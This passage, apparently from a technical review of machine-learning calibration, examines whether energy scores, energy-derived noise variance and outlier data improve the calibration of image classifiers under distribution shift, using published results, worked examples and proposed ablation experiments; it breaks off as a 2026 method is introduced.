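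Recent detectors have mostly used score temperatures near Liu and colleagues' setting. *Don't Collapse Your Features* uses 1. Gursoy and Mansard choose between 0.5 and 1 using only familiar images, and pick the settings that make their detector's three signals least correlated, a rule that doesn't measure how well the detector works. Familiar images alone cannot show which temperature best separates them from unfamiliar ones, so tuning the score temperature to a shift requires examples of the unfamiliar inputs or a good guess about their logits.

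### Rescaling each input separately

Some detectors adjust the scale for every image instead of choosing one temperature. SCALE multiplies an image's features by a factor that depends on how its total activation compares with that of its strongest features. LTS, by Djurisic and colleagues, applies a similar factor directly to the logits. AdaSCALE, a 2025 extension of SCALE, adjusts the cutoff for "strongest" for each image based on how much the strongest features change when the pixels change slightly. All three are designed to give familiar images a larger factor, which lowers their energy further.

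The factor can be computed without any example of the shift, but it relies on a pattern in the features that may not hold in another network. SCALE's large gain on ResNet-50 did not extend to the other networks Gursoy and Mansard tested. Besides the drop on ViT-B/16 described earlier, SCALE lowered AUROC from plain energy's 92.1% to 91.1% on RegNet, and from 77.3% to 70.7% on Swin-T.

These factors are also unsuitable for computing the class probabilities. Multiplying all the logits by 2 is the same as using a softmax temperature of 0.5, so a factor above 1 makes every prediction more confident, including those on unfamiliar images. One could still use the rescaled energy to set the variance of the noise and keep the original logits as the means.

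### How the variance divisor is chosen

The variance divisor has no effect on energy's AUROC or FPR95, but it does change the probabilities. For the two photographs from the previous section, with logits of −1 and −9 and of −101 and −109, the average confidence after adding noise is:

| Variance divisor | Nearby photograph | Distant photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9991 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.95 |
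| 100 | 0.9997 | 0.9991 |

The two-class formula gives 0.94 for the distant photograph at a divisor of 10. With a divisor of 100, the method barely changes the result for either photograph.

Willette and colleagues choose the divisor after training. They start at 1 and add 1 until the negative log-likelihood (NLL) with noise is no higher than the NLL without it. They say this is to avoid underconfidence on in-distribution data, and they name no shifted data for this step. The rule limits how much predictions on familiar data worsen, but it does not fit the divisor to blur, a new scanner or any other shift.

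An original calculation shows how the rule behaves. Suppose a two-class network gives its preferred class a probability of $p$ on a group of similar inputs and is right at a rate of $q$. Adding a small variance $v$ to each logit changes the average NLL by about

$$v\,(2p - 1)(q - p)$$

This is negative only if $p$ exceeds $q$, so noise helps only where the network is overconfident. If the network is calibrated or underconfident on these inputs, any noise raises the NLL. The divisor would then keep growing until random variation between draws ended the search.

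Even for an overconfident network, the search can stop before it reaches the best divisor. Suppose every held-out photograph has logits of −20 and −23, and the network is right about 90% of them. The network's softmax confidence is 0.953 and its NLL is 0.349. With a divisor of 5, noise raises the NLL to 0.352, so the search continues. With a divisor of 6, the NLL is 0.344 and the search stops. Average confidence is then 0.83, so the network has gone from 5 points overconfident to 7 points underconfident. The lowest NLL, 0.325, would require a divisor of about 17.

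The rule therefore accepts the first whole-number divisor at which the noise does not increase NLL. This may be reasonable for someone who wants the softest possible probabilities on unfamiliar inputs, since a smaller divisor adds more noise everywhere. But it can cancel the whole benefit of correcting overconfidence on familiar data, and worse calibration there would not show up in the NLL.

The right divisor for a shift depends on how accurate the network is on the shifted images. If the network classifies 90% of images like the distant photograph correctly, a divisor of about 5.7 gives the correct average confidence. If it classifies only 60% correctly, the divisor has to be about 0.2, which a search that only goes up from 1 cannot reach. The familiar data can't be used to tell which case applies.

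### Corrupted validation images

Deliberately corrupting the held-out images can supply the missing information. In 2021, Tomani and colleagues proposed fitting ordinary calibrators, such as temperature scaling, to perturbed validation images with their original labels. They found that this gave much better calibration under shift than fitting to clean images. One could set the variance divisor with the same data, by choosing the value with the lowest NLL on a mixture of clean and corrupted images. Energy has an advantage over a single temperature, which has to soften the predictions on clean images along with those on corrupted ones.

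This assumes that corrupting an image doesn't change its correct label, and that energy and accuracy are related in the same way under the artificial corruption as under the real shift. Only the first assumption is easy to check. If the corrupted images lead to a divisor of 5.7, and a new scanner produces images with the same energy that the network classifies with 60% accuracy, confidence will be 30 percentage points too high.

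There is evidence that energy tracks some shifts and not others. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *TEA* that energy rose and performance fell as test data moved further from the training distribution, which is the relationship a divisor based on energy relies on. Lu and colleagues, however, compared pictures of dogs, cars and birds from CIFAR-10 with pictures of the same classes from Tiny ImageNet. For a network trained only on CIFAR-10, distances in feature space changed considerably between the two sources, but the energies stayed much the same. They consider this a strength because it helps their method recognise a familiar class in an unfamiliar style. For calibration, stable energy is useful only if accuracy is stable too. If accuracy falls and energy does not rise, a divisor based on energy cannot soften the shifted predictions without softening the familiar ones equally.

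### Unrelated outlier data

Tuning on outlier data does not require guessing how the known classes might change in appearance. The outliers are examples from outside those classes, on which the calibrator's confidence should be low. But outliers alone cannot determine a divisor. If the goal is equal probabilities, more noise is always better and the best divisor approaches zero, so familiar images must be included to offset this. The result then depends on the number of outliers and the weight given to them.

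The approach also assumes that unfamiliar inputs in deployment have energies like those of the outliers used for tuning. Suppose the outliers are textures with an energy of 100, but the unfamiliar inputs in deployment are animals from new classes with an energy of 5. A divisor of 10 gives the textures a variance of 10 and the animals only 0.5, which leaves most of the confident predictions on the animals unchanged. Covariate shift can make predictions underconfident instead. A blurred dog may have the same energy as a texture and still be classified correctly, but a divisor chosen to flatten predictions on textures will flatten that one too. Familiar images hidden among the outliers, as in the Tiny ImageNet collection that Lu and colleagues used, also push the divisor towards underconfidence. Other calibrators can be trained on outliers too, so a fair test of energy has to give them the same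 data.

### Unlabelled images from the new source

Data from the shifted source gives the most direct information about the shift, but it often has no labels, and the stopping rule needs labels to compute the NLL. Yuan and colleagues instead use unlabelled images to change the network so that it gives those images lower energy. Their method, test-time energy adaptation, adjusts only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network and hold about 1% of its parameters. Each step lowers the energy of the incoming images and raises that of images sampled from the model, as in the density training described earlier. Without the sampled images, the network could simply lower the energy of every image.

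On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe corruption, adapting the network with energy raised accuracy from 56.47% to 83.34%. Much of that gain may not depend on energy, since just recomputing the normalisation layers' statistics from the test images raised accuracy to 79.56%. Yuan and colleagues also report that their method improved expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-10 by 2.43%, while two adaptation methods that push the network towards more confident predictions made it worse. That improvement is relative to an unadapted network, so it doesn't show whether energy adaptation calibrates better than a well-chosen temperature.

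Adaptation assumes that the incoming images share one shift and belong to the known classes. It can do damage even when the classes are right:

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean CIFAR-10 | 94.77 | 94.09 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Clean Tiny ImageNet | 63.19 | 51.65 |
| Cartoons | Photographs | 42.69 | 36.05 |
| Cartoons | Art | 29.79 | 31.44 |
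| Cartoons | Sketches | 29.47 | 22.88 |

A system that adapts continuously could therefore lose accuracy whenever ordinary images return, and a change of style can defeat it altogether.

This method is also difficult to combine with energy-derived variance. Adaptation lowers the energy of the shifted images, so with a fixed divisor they receive less noise and the network becomes more confident about them. That is appropriate only if accuracy improves enough to justify the confidence. When the cartoon-trained network was adapted to sketches, its accuracy fell, so the lower energy would have reduced the noise even though the predictions had become less reliable. If the incoming images include new classes, adaptation lowers their energy too, which weakens the signal meant to identify them.

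## Did energy-derived variance improve calibration in the original experiments?

Willette and colleagues' full model was much better calibrated than a plain distance-based classifier on corrupted images, but worse calibrated on clean ones. It also has learned covariances, and no published comparison separates their effect from that of the energy-derived variance, so it is unknown how much the energy-derived variance contributed to either difference.

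### What the experiments tested

The tests used Omniglot and MiniImageNet, two standard datasets for few-shot learning. Omniglot contains handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and MiniImageNet contains images from 100 ImageNet classes. All the networks were small and convolutional. In a "5-way 5-shot" task, a network receives five labelled images of each of five new classes and then classifies further images, called queries.

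Willette and colleagues created covariate shift by applying 17 kinds of corruption at five strengths each, and semantic shift by using queries from classes outside the task.

The most informative baseline is the prototype network, the basic distance-based classifier described earlier, which has no learned covariances or added noise. The baselines used ordinary temperature scaling, so the new method was compared with temperature-scaled probabilities rather than raw softmax outputs. For 5-way 5-shot tasks, the table compares the prototype network with the diagonal model, the version of the new method that learns one variance per feature. ECE is in percentage points, and lower is better throughout.

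| Test images | Measure | Prototype network | Diagonal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, clean and corrupted | ECE | 34.08 | **5.87** |
| Omniglot, clean and corrupted | NLL | 6.53 | **1.01** |
| Omniglot, clean only | ECE | **0.09** | 1.07 |
| Omniglot, unseen classes | ECE | 68.50 | **33.95** |
| MiniImageNet, clean and corrupted | ECE | 27.75 | **15.57** |
| MiniImageNet, clean only | ECE | **4.09** | 8.32 |

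### Large gains under corruption

A model can lower its ECE by flattening every prediction until it is useless, so the NLL is an important check. The diagonal model's NLL was 1.01, lower than the 1.61 (log 5) it would get by giving each of the five classes a probability of one fifth. Even if clean images made up a sixth of the average and contributed no loss, the corrupted images would average about 1.21, still below 1.61, so the model's predictions on them were informative.

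The prototype network's NLL of 6.53 is far worse than that of a uniform guess. If the network was almost always near 100% confident, its ECE of 34 points would mean it was wrong about a third of the time. Nearly all the loss would then come from those mistakes. Their average loss would be about 19, which corresponds to giving the true class a probability of roughly one in 180 million.

The gaps between squared distances have no upper limit, so such extreme values are easy to reach. The baseline is therefore especially prone to overconfidence under distribution shift, and any method that softens its predictions has a lot of room to improve calibration.

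On unseen Omniglot classes, the calibration error halved but remained large. If one answer in five counts as correct by chance, as other results in the paper suggest, the two ECEs correspond to average confidences of about 88% and, for the diagonal model, 54%, when the ideal is 20%. The diagonal model would then still be giving more than half of the probability, on average, to one of the five characters it knew when shown a character from outside the task.

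### The cost on clean images

On clean Omniglot, ECE rose by about one point, which few users would notice. The diagonal model was probably underconfident there, because prototype networks usually classify more than 99% of clean Omniglot queries correctly in this setting, which leaves less than a point of room for overconfidence. On MiniImageNet, ECE doubled to 8.32 points, which is a more serious error for ordinary images.

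Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often corrupted images occur. If the averages in the table give equal weight to the clean set and to each of the five strengths of corruption, the average ECE on corrupted images alone is 40.9 for the prototype network and 6.8 for the diagonal model on Omniglot, and 32.5 and 17.0 on MiniImageNet. When ECE is weighted by how often each kind of image occurs, the diagonal model has the lower average on Omniglot once about 3% of images are corrupted, and on MiniImageNet once just over a fifth are. Both thresholds would be higher if most of the corruption were mild, since the prototype network would then presumably be less overconfident.

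### Where Reptile did better

The baseline Reptile did better than the new method on tasks with 20 classes and one labelled example of each (20-way 1-shot). Reptile is a meta-learning method that looks for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few steps of ordinary training. On 5-way 5-shot MiniImageNet, Reptile had a lower ECE than the diagonal model on clean images and a lower NLL on corrupted ones.

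Reptile avoids the worst overconfidence without energy-derived variance or learned class covariances. This may be because its logits come from an ordinary last layer instead of squared distances, but the experiments do not test this explanation. Reptile's results make the comparison with the prototype network look less impressive, because some of the improvement in the table may only correct a weakness of squared-distance logits that other few-shot methods do not share.

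### Detection hardly changed

Willette and colleagues also used the AUPR to measure how well each model separates familiar queries from those of unseen classes. The AUPR is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of flagged inputs that belong to the target group) against recall (the share of the target group that is flagged). A perfect detector scores 1. On corrupted Omniglot, the two models scored 0.867 and 0.869.

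The added noise could not have affected these figures, because the AUPR is calculated from the energy of the logits before noise is added. The figures therefore compare energies computed from plain distances with energies computed with learned covariances, and the two did about equally well on this measure. The prototype network's own energies could plausibly have guided the noise just as well. These figures don't establish that, because good calibration under corruption requires energy to be higher on images that the network gets wrong, which the AUPR doesn't measure.

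The paper's abstract changed in line with this result. In October 2021, Willette and colleagues wrote that their procedure gave a predictive distribution "which can better separate OOD data" and was well calibrated under shift. The final version, from March 2022, keeps only the claim about calibration, as does the abstract of their ICLR 2022 poster.

### The covariances could explain some of the gain

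The diagonal model differs from the prototype network in at least two ways. It rescales distances with learned covariances, and it adds noise whose variance depends on energy. Either change can make the predicted probabilities less extreme.

For the earlier photograph, with logits of −1 and −9, the plain softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.9997. If the learned variance is 4 for every feature, the covariance formula divides the squared distances by 4 and then halves them. The logits become −0.125 and −1.125, and the probability of "cat" falls to 0.73 without any noise. In this case the covariance has the same effect as a temperature of 8.

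Learned covariances can also reduce the effect of changes in particular feature directions, which a single temperature cannot do. If blurring moves an image's features by 6 units in a direction where the learned variance is 9, it adds 4 to the rescaled squared distance instead of 36. The blur then has little effect on the classification, which could improve accuracy as well as calibration.

Independent evidence suggests that modelling the spread of each class helps in few-shot learning. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2021) developed MetaQDA, a Bayesian version of quadratic discriminant analysis, a classical method that gives each class its own centre and covariance. MetaQDA learns only the final classifier, on top of features from any existing network, and its developers report better-calibrated predictions. Because MetaQDA also averages over uncertainty about the centres and covariances, it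 is not a direct test of the covariances in the diagonal model, but its results do show that a few-shot classifier can become better calibrated without energy-derived variance.

Willette and colleagues separately examined the learned covariance matrices' eigenvalues, which measure the spread along each matrix's main directions. This analysis is relevant to whether the set encoder learns useful covariances, but not to the noise.

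The cause of the higher ECE on clean images is also unclear. The rule for choosing the variance divisor limits the NLL on familiar data but not the ECE, so the increase could come from the noise, the covariances or both.

### A hotter temperature might do the same

Even if the noise caused all of the softening, its dependence on energy might not matter. A fixed temperature can also improve calibration a lot on corrupted images while worsening it only slightly on clean ones, as an invented example shows. A two-class network is always right on clean images, where the gap between its logits is 24, and right on 70% of corrupted images, where the gap is 6.

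| Images | Accuracy | Confidence at $T = 1$ | ECE at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 5$ | ECE at $T = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 1.000 | 0.0 | 0.992 | 0.8 |
| Corrupted | 70% | 0.998 | 29.8 | 0.769 | 6.9 |

A temperature of 5 raises the ECE by less than a point on clean images and lowers it by 23 points on corrupted ones, much like the published Omniglot results. The clean ECE barely changes because the logit gap on clean images is 24, which is still large after dividing by 5. If that gap were 9, the same temperature would lower clean confidence to 0.86 and raise the clean ECE to 14 points. A fixed temperature can therefore replace the energy-derived noise only if the logit gaps are much larger on clean images than on corrupted ones, and the published averages do not show whether they are.

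Giving the baselines temperature scaling does not resolve this objection. In the example, the network makes no mistakes on clean images, so lowering the temperature always reduces its NLL there, and fitting to familiar data would never produce a temperature of 5. The prototype network's ECE of 0.09 on clean Omniglot shows that its temperature suited clean images very well. The diagonal model had a larger error on clean images but did better on corrupted ones. A fair comparison would also allow baseline temperatures that increase the error on clean images in order to reduce it on corrupted ones.

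### The experiment that would isolate the variance

Separating these explanations requires results for several combinations of distances and final steps. Only two of those below have published results:

| Distances | Final step | Omniglot ECE, clean and corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Softmax with ordinary temperature scaling | 34.08 |
| Learned covariances | Energy-derived variance | 5.87 |
| Learned covariances | Softmax with ordinary temperature scaling | not reported |
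| Plain | Energy-derived variance | not reported |
| Learned covariances | Softmax with a hotter fixed temperature | not reported |
| Learned covariances | Same variances, shuffled among images | not reported |

The most important missing result is the ECE for learned covariances with an ordinary temperature-scaled softmax. An ECE of 30 would mean that the noise caused nearly all of the improvement, and an ECE of 7 would mean that it caused almost none. The test would take little compute, because the noise is added only at prediction time and an experimenter could reuse the same trained network and logits without it.

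Adding the noise to plain distances would show whether the two changes depend on each other. They might, because the covariances change the energies and therefore the amount of noise. The prototype network needs no modification for this test, because its distance logits already give mostly positive energies.

The hotter temperature has to match the full model's performance on clean data, because otherwise whichever method softens more would have an advantage. One could start from the temperature with the lowest clean NLL and raise it until the clean NLL equals the full model's. If the full model still had a lower NLL and Brier score on corrupted images, then varying the softening between images would be better than softening them all equally. If the full model's clean NLL were lower than any fixed temperature could reach, that would also be evidence in its favour.

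The most direct test of whether energy assigns noise to the right images is to shuffle the variances, giving each image the variance computed for another. The total noise stays the same, but each image's noise no longer depends on its own energy. Shuffling across all clean and corrupted test images would show whether noise has to increase with corruption to improve calibration. A second test could shuffle only among images with the same strength of corruption. Average noise would still rise with corruption, but among equally corrupted images, those with higher energy would no longer get more noise.

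If the second shuffle did little harm and the first did a lot, energy would be useful for estimating how corrupted a batch of images is, but not for deciding which predictions within it to doubt. NLL and the Brier score would be better metrics here than ECE, which does not measure how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones.

No independent group appears to have run these tests or repeated the original ones. Later work on uncertainty in meta-learning has used other methods. *Tractable Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning* (2026), for example, also learns a low-rank covariance, but uses it as part of a prior for Bayesian inference on a linearised network. That method predicts numbers instead of classes, so it has no class logits from which to compute an energy, and its results are not evidence for or against those of Willette and colleagues.

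## Does energy still help once other calibrators see the same outlier data?

The few-shot experiments cannot separate the effect of energy from that of learned covariances. Kim and Kwon's calibrator allows a cleaner test on ordinary classifiers, because it leaves the trained network unchanged and uses each image's energy to adjust the softmax temperature for that image. It beat six other calibrators on corrupted images, but it was the only one fitted with outlier data. When Roschewitz and colleagues gave the other calibrators the same outliers, energy no longer had a significant advantage.

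### A temperature that depends on energy

The method starts from $T_{ts}$, the temperature that ordinary temperature scaling fits to held-out familiar images. It then computes the energies of those images and of some outliers, and fits two Gaussian curves. One curve, $P_{\text{correct}}$, describes the energies of images that the network classifies correctly. The other, $P_{\text{wrong}}$, describes the energies of its mistakes together with those of all the outliers, since no answer is right for an outlier. The temperature for an image is

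$$T(x) = T_{ts} - \theta_1 P_{\text{correct}}(E(x)) + \theta_2 P_{\text{wrong}}(E(x))$$

The temperature falls when an input's energy is typical of correct answers, which sharpens the probabilities, and rises when the energy is typical of mistakes. Kim and Kwon choose $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ to minimize the squared error between probabilities and labels over the familiar images and outliers together. The predicted class stays the same as long as the temperature is positive, but the formula does not guarantee this.

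Unlike energy-derived variance, which can only lower confidence, this method can raise or lower it. It also works with the negative energies of ordinary classifiers, because it fits its curves to the network's own energies.

Suppose $T_{ts}$ is 1.5, correct answers have energies around −12, and mistakes and outliers have energies around −7, both with a standard deviation of 2. Let $\theta_1$ be 2 and $\theta_2$ be 10. Each curve is 0.1995 high at its centre and 0.0088 high at the centre of the other. For an image with energy −7, the temperature is 1.5 − 2 × 0.0088 + 10 × 0.1995 = 3.48. In every row below, the top logit is 6 above two equal rivals, so the plain softmax confidence is always 0.995:

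| Logits | Energy | Temperature | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22, 16, 16 | −22 | 1.50 | 0.965 |
| 12, 6, 6 | −12 | 1.19 | 0.987 |
| 7, 1, 1 | −7 | 3.48 | 0.737 |
| 2, −4, −4 | −2 | 1.59 | 0.956 |
| −3, −9, −9 | 3 | 1.50 | 0.965 |

The method works as intended at energies of −12 and −7 but fails at extreme energies. This criticism is original to this report. Both curves fall toward zero in their tails, so the temperature returns to $T_{ts}$ however unfamiliar the image is. At an energy of 3, the curve for mistakes is about six million times as high as the curve for correct answers, but the method makes almost no adjustment because both heights are tiny. A formula based on the ratio of the curves would not have this problem.

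Energies this high may be rare in practice, because the energy in a ten-class network approaches −2.30 as unfamiliar inputs produce smaller logits. But in the example, the temperature has already fallen back to 1.59 at an energy of −2.

### Results against calibrators without outliers

For CIFAR-10, Kim and Kwon fitted the calibrator to 5,000 familiar images and 100 house numbers from SVHN. They used 400 house numbers for CIFAR-100, also with 5,000 familiar images, and 3,500 textures for ImageNet, with 12,500 familiar images. They then measured ECE on clean images and on 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths, and averaged it over the six levels. Isotonic regression, one of the rivals, fits a non-decreasing curve that maps confidence to accuracy. The table gives six of their ten networks:

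| Data and network | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Energy, no outliers | Energy, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet201 | 12.90 | 9.30 | 5.78 | 5.44 | **4.47** |
| CIFAR-10, SE-ResNet50 | 14.80 | 10.17 | 8.13 | 7.53 | **6.28** |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet201 | 22.79 | 11.21 | 8.14 | 6.91 | **5.94** |
| CIFAR-100, VGG19 | 32.49 | 12.54 | 8.65 | 10.45 | **7.35** |
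| ImageNet, DenseNet201 | 6.99 | 5.49 | 6.37 | 5.49 | **4.92** |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 7.32 | 5.57 | 6.77 | 5.57 | **5.31** |

The full method had the lowest error on all ten networks, but it was the only one that used outlier data. The results without outliers, from the paper's supplement, are therefore more informative about energy itself. On CIFAR-10 with DenseNet201, energy without outliers achieved about four fifths of the full method's improvement over temperature scaling. The evidence for energy is weaker when compared with isotonic regression, which used neither energy nor outliers and came within 0.34 points. Across the four CIFAR-10 networks, the lead over isotonic regression was 0.3 to 0.7 points.

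On CIFAR-100, energy without outliers beat the best competing method on only one of four networks. On ImageNet, it matched temperature scaling to two decimal places, so the energy adjustment apparently did nothing until outliers were available. The choice of outliers hardly mattered. On CIFAR-10, the error was 4.51 when fitting with textures and 4.47 with house numbers.

The gains were larger on images further from the training data. For ResNet18, the calibrator had an ECE of 11.81 on artistic versions of ImageNet classes, compared with 19.76 for temperature scaling, and 11.53 on sketches, compared with 18.83. As with the few-shot results, a higher fixed temperature might have reduced ECE by a similar amount. Kim and Kwon could have tested this by fitting temperature scaling to the same outliers, but they did not.

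The transformer tests compared the method only with uncalibrated probabilities. ECE fell from 9.53 to 7.55 on ViT-B/32 and from 9.91 to 8.90 on Swin-T, but only from 8.73 to 8.45 on ViT-B/16. Energy was also a weak detector on ViT-B/16 in Gursoy and Mansard's tests, so a calibrator that relies on energy would probably struggle there.

### The same outliers for every calibrator

Roschewitz and colleagues ran the missing comparison in 2025. They also replaced artificial corruptions with eight tasks in which the data change for more realistic reasons:

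| Task | Classes | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 and Entity30 | 17 and 30 | Some subtypes of each broad class | Other subtypes of the same classes |
| iCam | 182 | Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places |
| DomainNet | 345 | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings and drawings |
| EMBED | 4 | Mammograms from one scanner | Other scanners and one other image format |
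| CXR | 2 | One chest X-ray collection | Another collection |
| RETINA | 5 | Eye scans from the United States | Eye scans from France and India |
| CameLyon | 2 | Tissue slides from three hospitals | Slides from two other hospitals |

They trained 420 models, using five different losses for each of 84 combinations of network and task. Of these combinations, 48 come from training six architectures from scratch on each of eight tasks. The other 36 come from fine-tuning large pretrained models, four on each task plus a fifth on each medical task.

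They then fitted energy calibration and three ordinary calibrators (temperature scaling, isotonic regression and IROVaTS), each with and without outliers. The outliers were always textures, even when the main data were mammograms or tissue slides. For the ordinary calibrators, they labelled each outlier with a probability of $1/K$ for each of the $K$ classes, so that fitting would favour even probabilities on outliers.

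Under shift, calibrators fitted with outliers did best on all eight tasks, by both ECE and Brier score. Plain temperature scaling with outliers was the most consistent and did at least as well as energy. This also held for the fine-tuned models, where it had the best average calibration across familiar and shifted data on six of the eight tasks.

For the models trained from scratch, the researchers ranked every combination of loss and calibrator by ECE within each pairing of architecture and task, and the appendix reports statistical tests on these ranks. A Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain, and a Nemenyi test then checks which pairs of combinations differ. On shifted images, calibrators that used outliers differed significantly from those that didn't. Once the researchers controlled for outliers, they found no significant differences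 between calibrators, so energy had no detectable advantage with or without outliers.

The Nemenyi test could miss a small benefit because it corrects for hundreds of pairwise comparisons, so its failure to find a difference does not prove that the methods are equal. But temperature scaling did at least as well as energy on average, so energy does not seem to have had a consistent benefit that the test missed.

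The comparison is slightly uneven in another way. The energy method gives outliers a target of zero for every class instead of $1/K$. With squared error this makes no difference, because

$$\sum_k \left(p_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2 = \sum_k p_k^2 - \frac{1}{K}$$

and subtracting a constant does not change which settings are best. The losses do differ, however. Temperature scaling used the cross-entropy, an extension of NLL to labels that are themselves probabilities. It keeps pushing hard against an extremely confident prediction on an outlier, while squared error becomes nearly flat there. Some of the success of temperature scaling could therefore come from its loss, and a stricter test would fit both calibrators with the same one.

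Training can also soften predictions without outliers. One of the five training losses combined label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's weight to the other classes, with a penalty on overconfident predictions. Without any calibrator, networks trained with this loss had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On Living17 and Entity30, their ECE was about half that of ordinary training. In the statistical test, they did not differ significantly from calibrators fitted with outliers.

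### Implications for energy-derived variance

Roschewitz and colleagues did not test energy-derived variance, so their result is only indirect evidence about it. In an ordinary classifier, both methods use energy to identify the predictions that need more softening. If energy does not do this well enough to beat a fixed temperature, using it to set a variance instead is unlikely to help much.

Energy-derived variance could still do better, because its noise keeps growing as energy rises, whereas Kim and Kwon's adjustment disappears in the tails. Willette and colleagues also used distance-based logits, whose energy has a fixed meaning that an ordinary classifier's energy lacks. The outlier-matched test therefore provides little evidence about the few-shot results, but it weakens the case for adding energy-derived variance to an existing image classifier.

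A simple, direct test would be to add a constant to the energies of an ordinary network, fit that constant and the variance divisor to familiar images and outliers, and compare the result with temperature scaling fitted to the same data with the same loss.

### Why outliers help, and what they cost

An invented example shows how a fixed temperature can benefit from pictures of textures. A two-class network has a logit gap of 4 on every familiar image and is right on 98.2% of them, so it is perfectly calibrated at a temperature of 1. On images from a new source, the gap is 3 and it is right on only 85%. The outliers also produce a gap of 3, and their labels give each class one half. Fitting one temperature to the familiar images and outliers gives:

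| Outliers per 100 familiar images | Fitted temperature | Confidence on familiar images (98.2% right) | Confidence on shifted images (85% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 98.2% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 1.34 | 95.2% | 90.3% |
| 25 | 1.68 | 91.5% | 85.6% |
| 50 | 2.12 | 86.8% | 80.4% |

The outliers contain no information about the new source, but they raise the temperature, which the shifted images happen to require. With 10 outliers per 100, calibration error rises from zero to 3 points on familiar images and falls from about 10 points to 5 on shifted ones. The average error over all images falls only if more than about 38% of them are shifted. With 50 outliers per 100, the network is underconfident on both familiar and shifted images.

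Energy ought to improve on this. A calibrator that used a temperature of 1 for familiar images and 1.73 for shifted ones would have no error on either, but it can only tell them apart by energy if the shifted images have noticeably higher energies. Kim and Kwon found that energy rose and became more variable as corruption of CIFAR-10 images grew stronger and accuracy fell. The results on natural shifts suggest that energy is less informative for those, although Roschewitz and colleagues do not report how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

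The best number of outliers varied by task, but Roschewitz and colleagues chose to use about 10% as many outliers as familiar calibration images. For most calibrators and tasks, any other share they tried that improved calibration on one kind of image worsened it on the other. By the same measure, Kim and Kwon used 2% for CIFAR-10, 8% for CIFAR-100 and 28% for ImageNet.

Even with 10% outliers, calibration on familiar images got worse. This trade-off was visible on five of the eight tasks, and the effect of outliers on familiar images was statistically significant. But Kim and Kwon report that their method improves calibration on clean images too. The two findings may be compatible, since Kim and Kwon use only 2% outliers for CIFAR-10, and networks often have such large logit gaps on clean CIFAR-10 images that extra softening does little harm.

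Other methods face the same trade-off without using outliers. *Post Hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (Tomani and colleagues, 2021) proposed fitting calibrators to perturbed images, but Kim and Kwon note that this left clean images worse calibrated than no calibration at all. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports another case, using satellite images obscured by artificial cloud. At a middling severity, temperature scaling fitted to clear images barely changed one network's ECE, from 40.0 points to 40.3. Replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process, which models uncertainty directly, roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clear images, from about 3.6 points to 10.8.

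Outliers could do more harm on some newer architectures. Hekler (2025) reports that networks such as ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT are systematically underconfident on familiar data, and that their calibration error shrinks as distribution shift grows. These networks need a temperature below 1 on familiar images, but outliers push the fitted temperature up.

### Outliers can make ensembles worse

Roschewitz and colleagues also averaged the predictions of three randomly chosen models, which improved calibration under shift whatever calibrator they used. But contrary to the main recommendation, fitting the calibrators with outliers often worsened the ensemble's calibration on shifted images, notably on RETINA, EMBED and CameLyon, and harmed it even more on familiar ones.

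A likely reason is that averaging already lowers confidence. When the models disagree, the highest probability in their averaged prediction is lower than the average of their individual highest probabilities, while accuracy usually rises. Suppose that under shift each model has 88% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the ensemble has 83% confidence and 84% accuracy. The ensemble is almost perfectly calibrated even though each model is overconfident. If outliers first reduce each model's confidence to 80%, each model is calibrated, but the ensemble's confidence might fall to 75%, 9 points below its accuracy.

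They therefore recommend calibrating each model in an ensemble with ordinary temperature scaling, without outliers, before averaging. Calibrating after averaging gave lower errors on familiar images for five of the eight tasks, but higher errors under shift. The best results overall came from ensembles of fine-tuned pretrained models, which require running several models for each image.

### Density-aware calibration

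Energy summarises only the last layer. *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (Tomani et al., 2023) introduced density-aware calibration, which also looks for signs of unfamiliarity in earlier layers. It measures how far an image's features lie from their nearest neighbours at several layers and uses those distances to rescale the image's logits. An ordinary calibrator such as temperature scaling then adjusts the rescaled logits.

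Kim and Kwon tried adding it to their own method and to ensemble temperature scaling, which mixes temperature-scaled probabilities with the original and uniform ones:

| Corrupted data | Ensemble temperature scaling | With density | Energy | Energy with density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.33 | 8.59 | **5.98** | 7.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21 | 11.97 | 11.92 | **8.99** |
| ImageNet | 7.34 | 5.07 | **4.96** | 5.72 |

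Density helped the ordinary calibrator on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it made that calibrator perform almost as well as the energy method, even though only the energy method had used outlier data. Combining density with energy helped on CIFAR-100 but hurt on the other two datasets, perhaps because both signals lowered confidence on the same images, and together lowered it too much.

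These figures are not comparable with those in the main comparison, because the networks or settings must have differed. Spline calibration, another competing method, has an error of 15.12 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images here. In the main comparison, its average error over clean and corrupted images is 7.76, which implies an error of at most 9.3 on the corrupted ones.

On natural shifts, density-aware calibration had mixed effects. Roschewitz and colleagues found that it improved calibration substantially on mammograms and changed little on Living17, Entity30 and chest X-rays. On tissue slides, combining it with energy or IROVaTS made calibration under shift worse. The idea has since spread to other tasks, such as 3D object detection, where *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) uses an estimate of feature density to adjust the temperature of each prediction.

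### Evidence from 2026

No study appears to have repeated the outlier-matched comparison, but several from 2026 bear on whether a calibrator needs energy or outliers at all. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, set the temperature of each image by the rank of its confidence among the calibration images:

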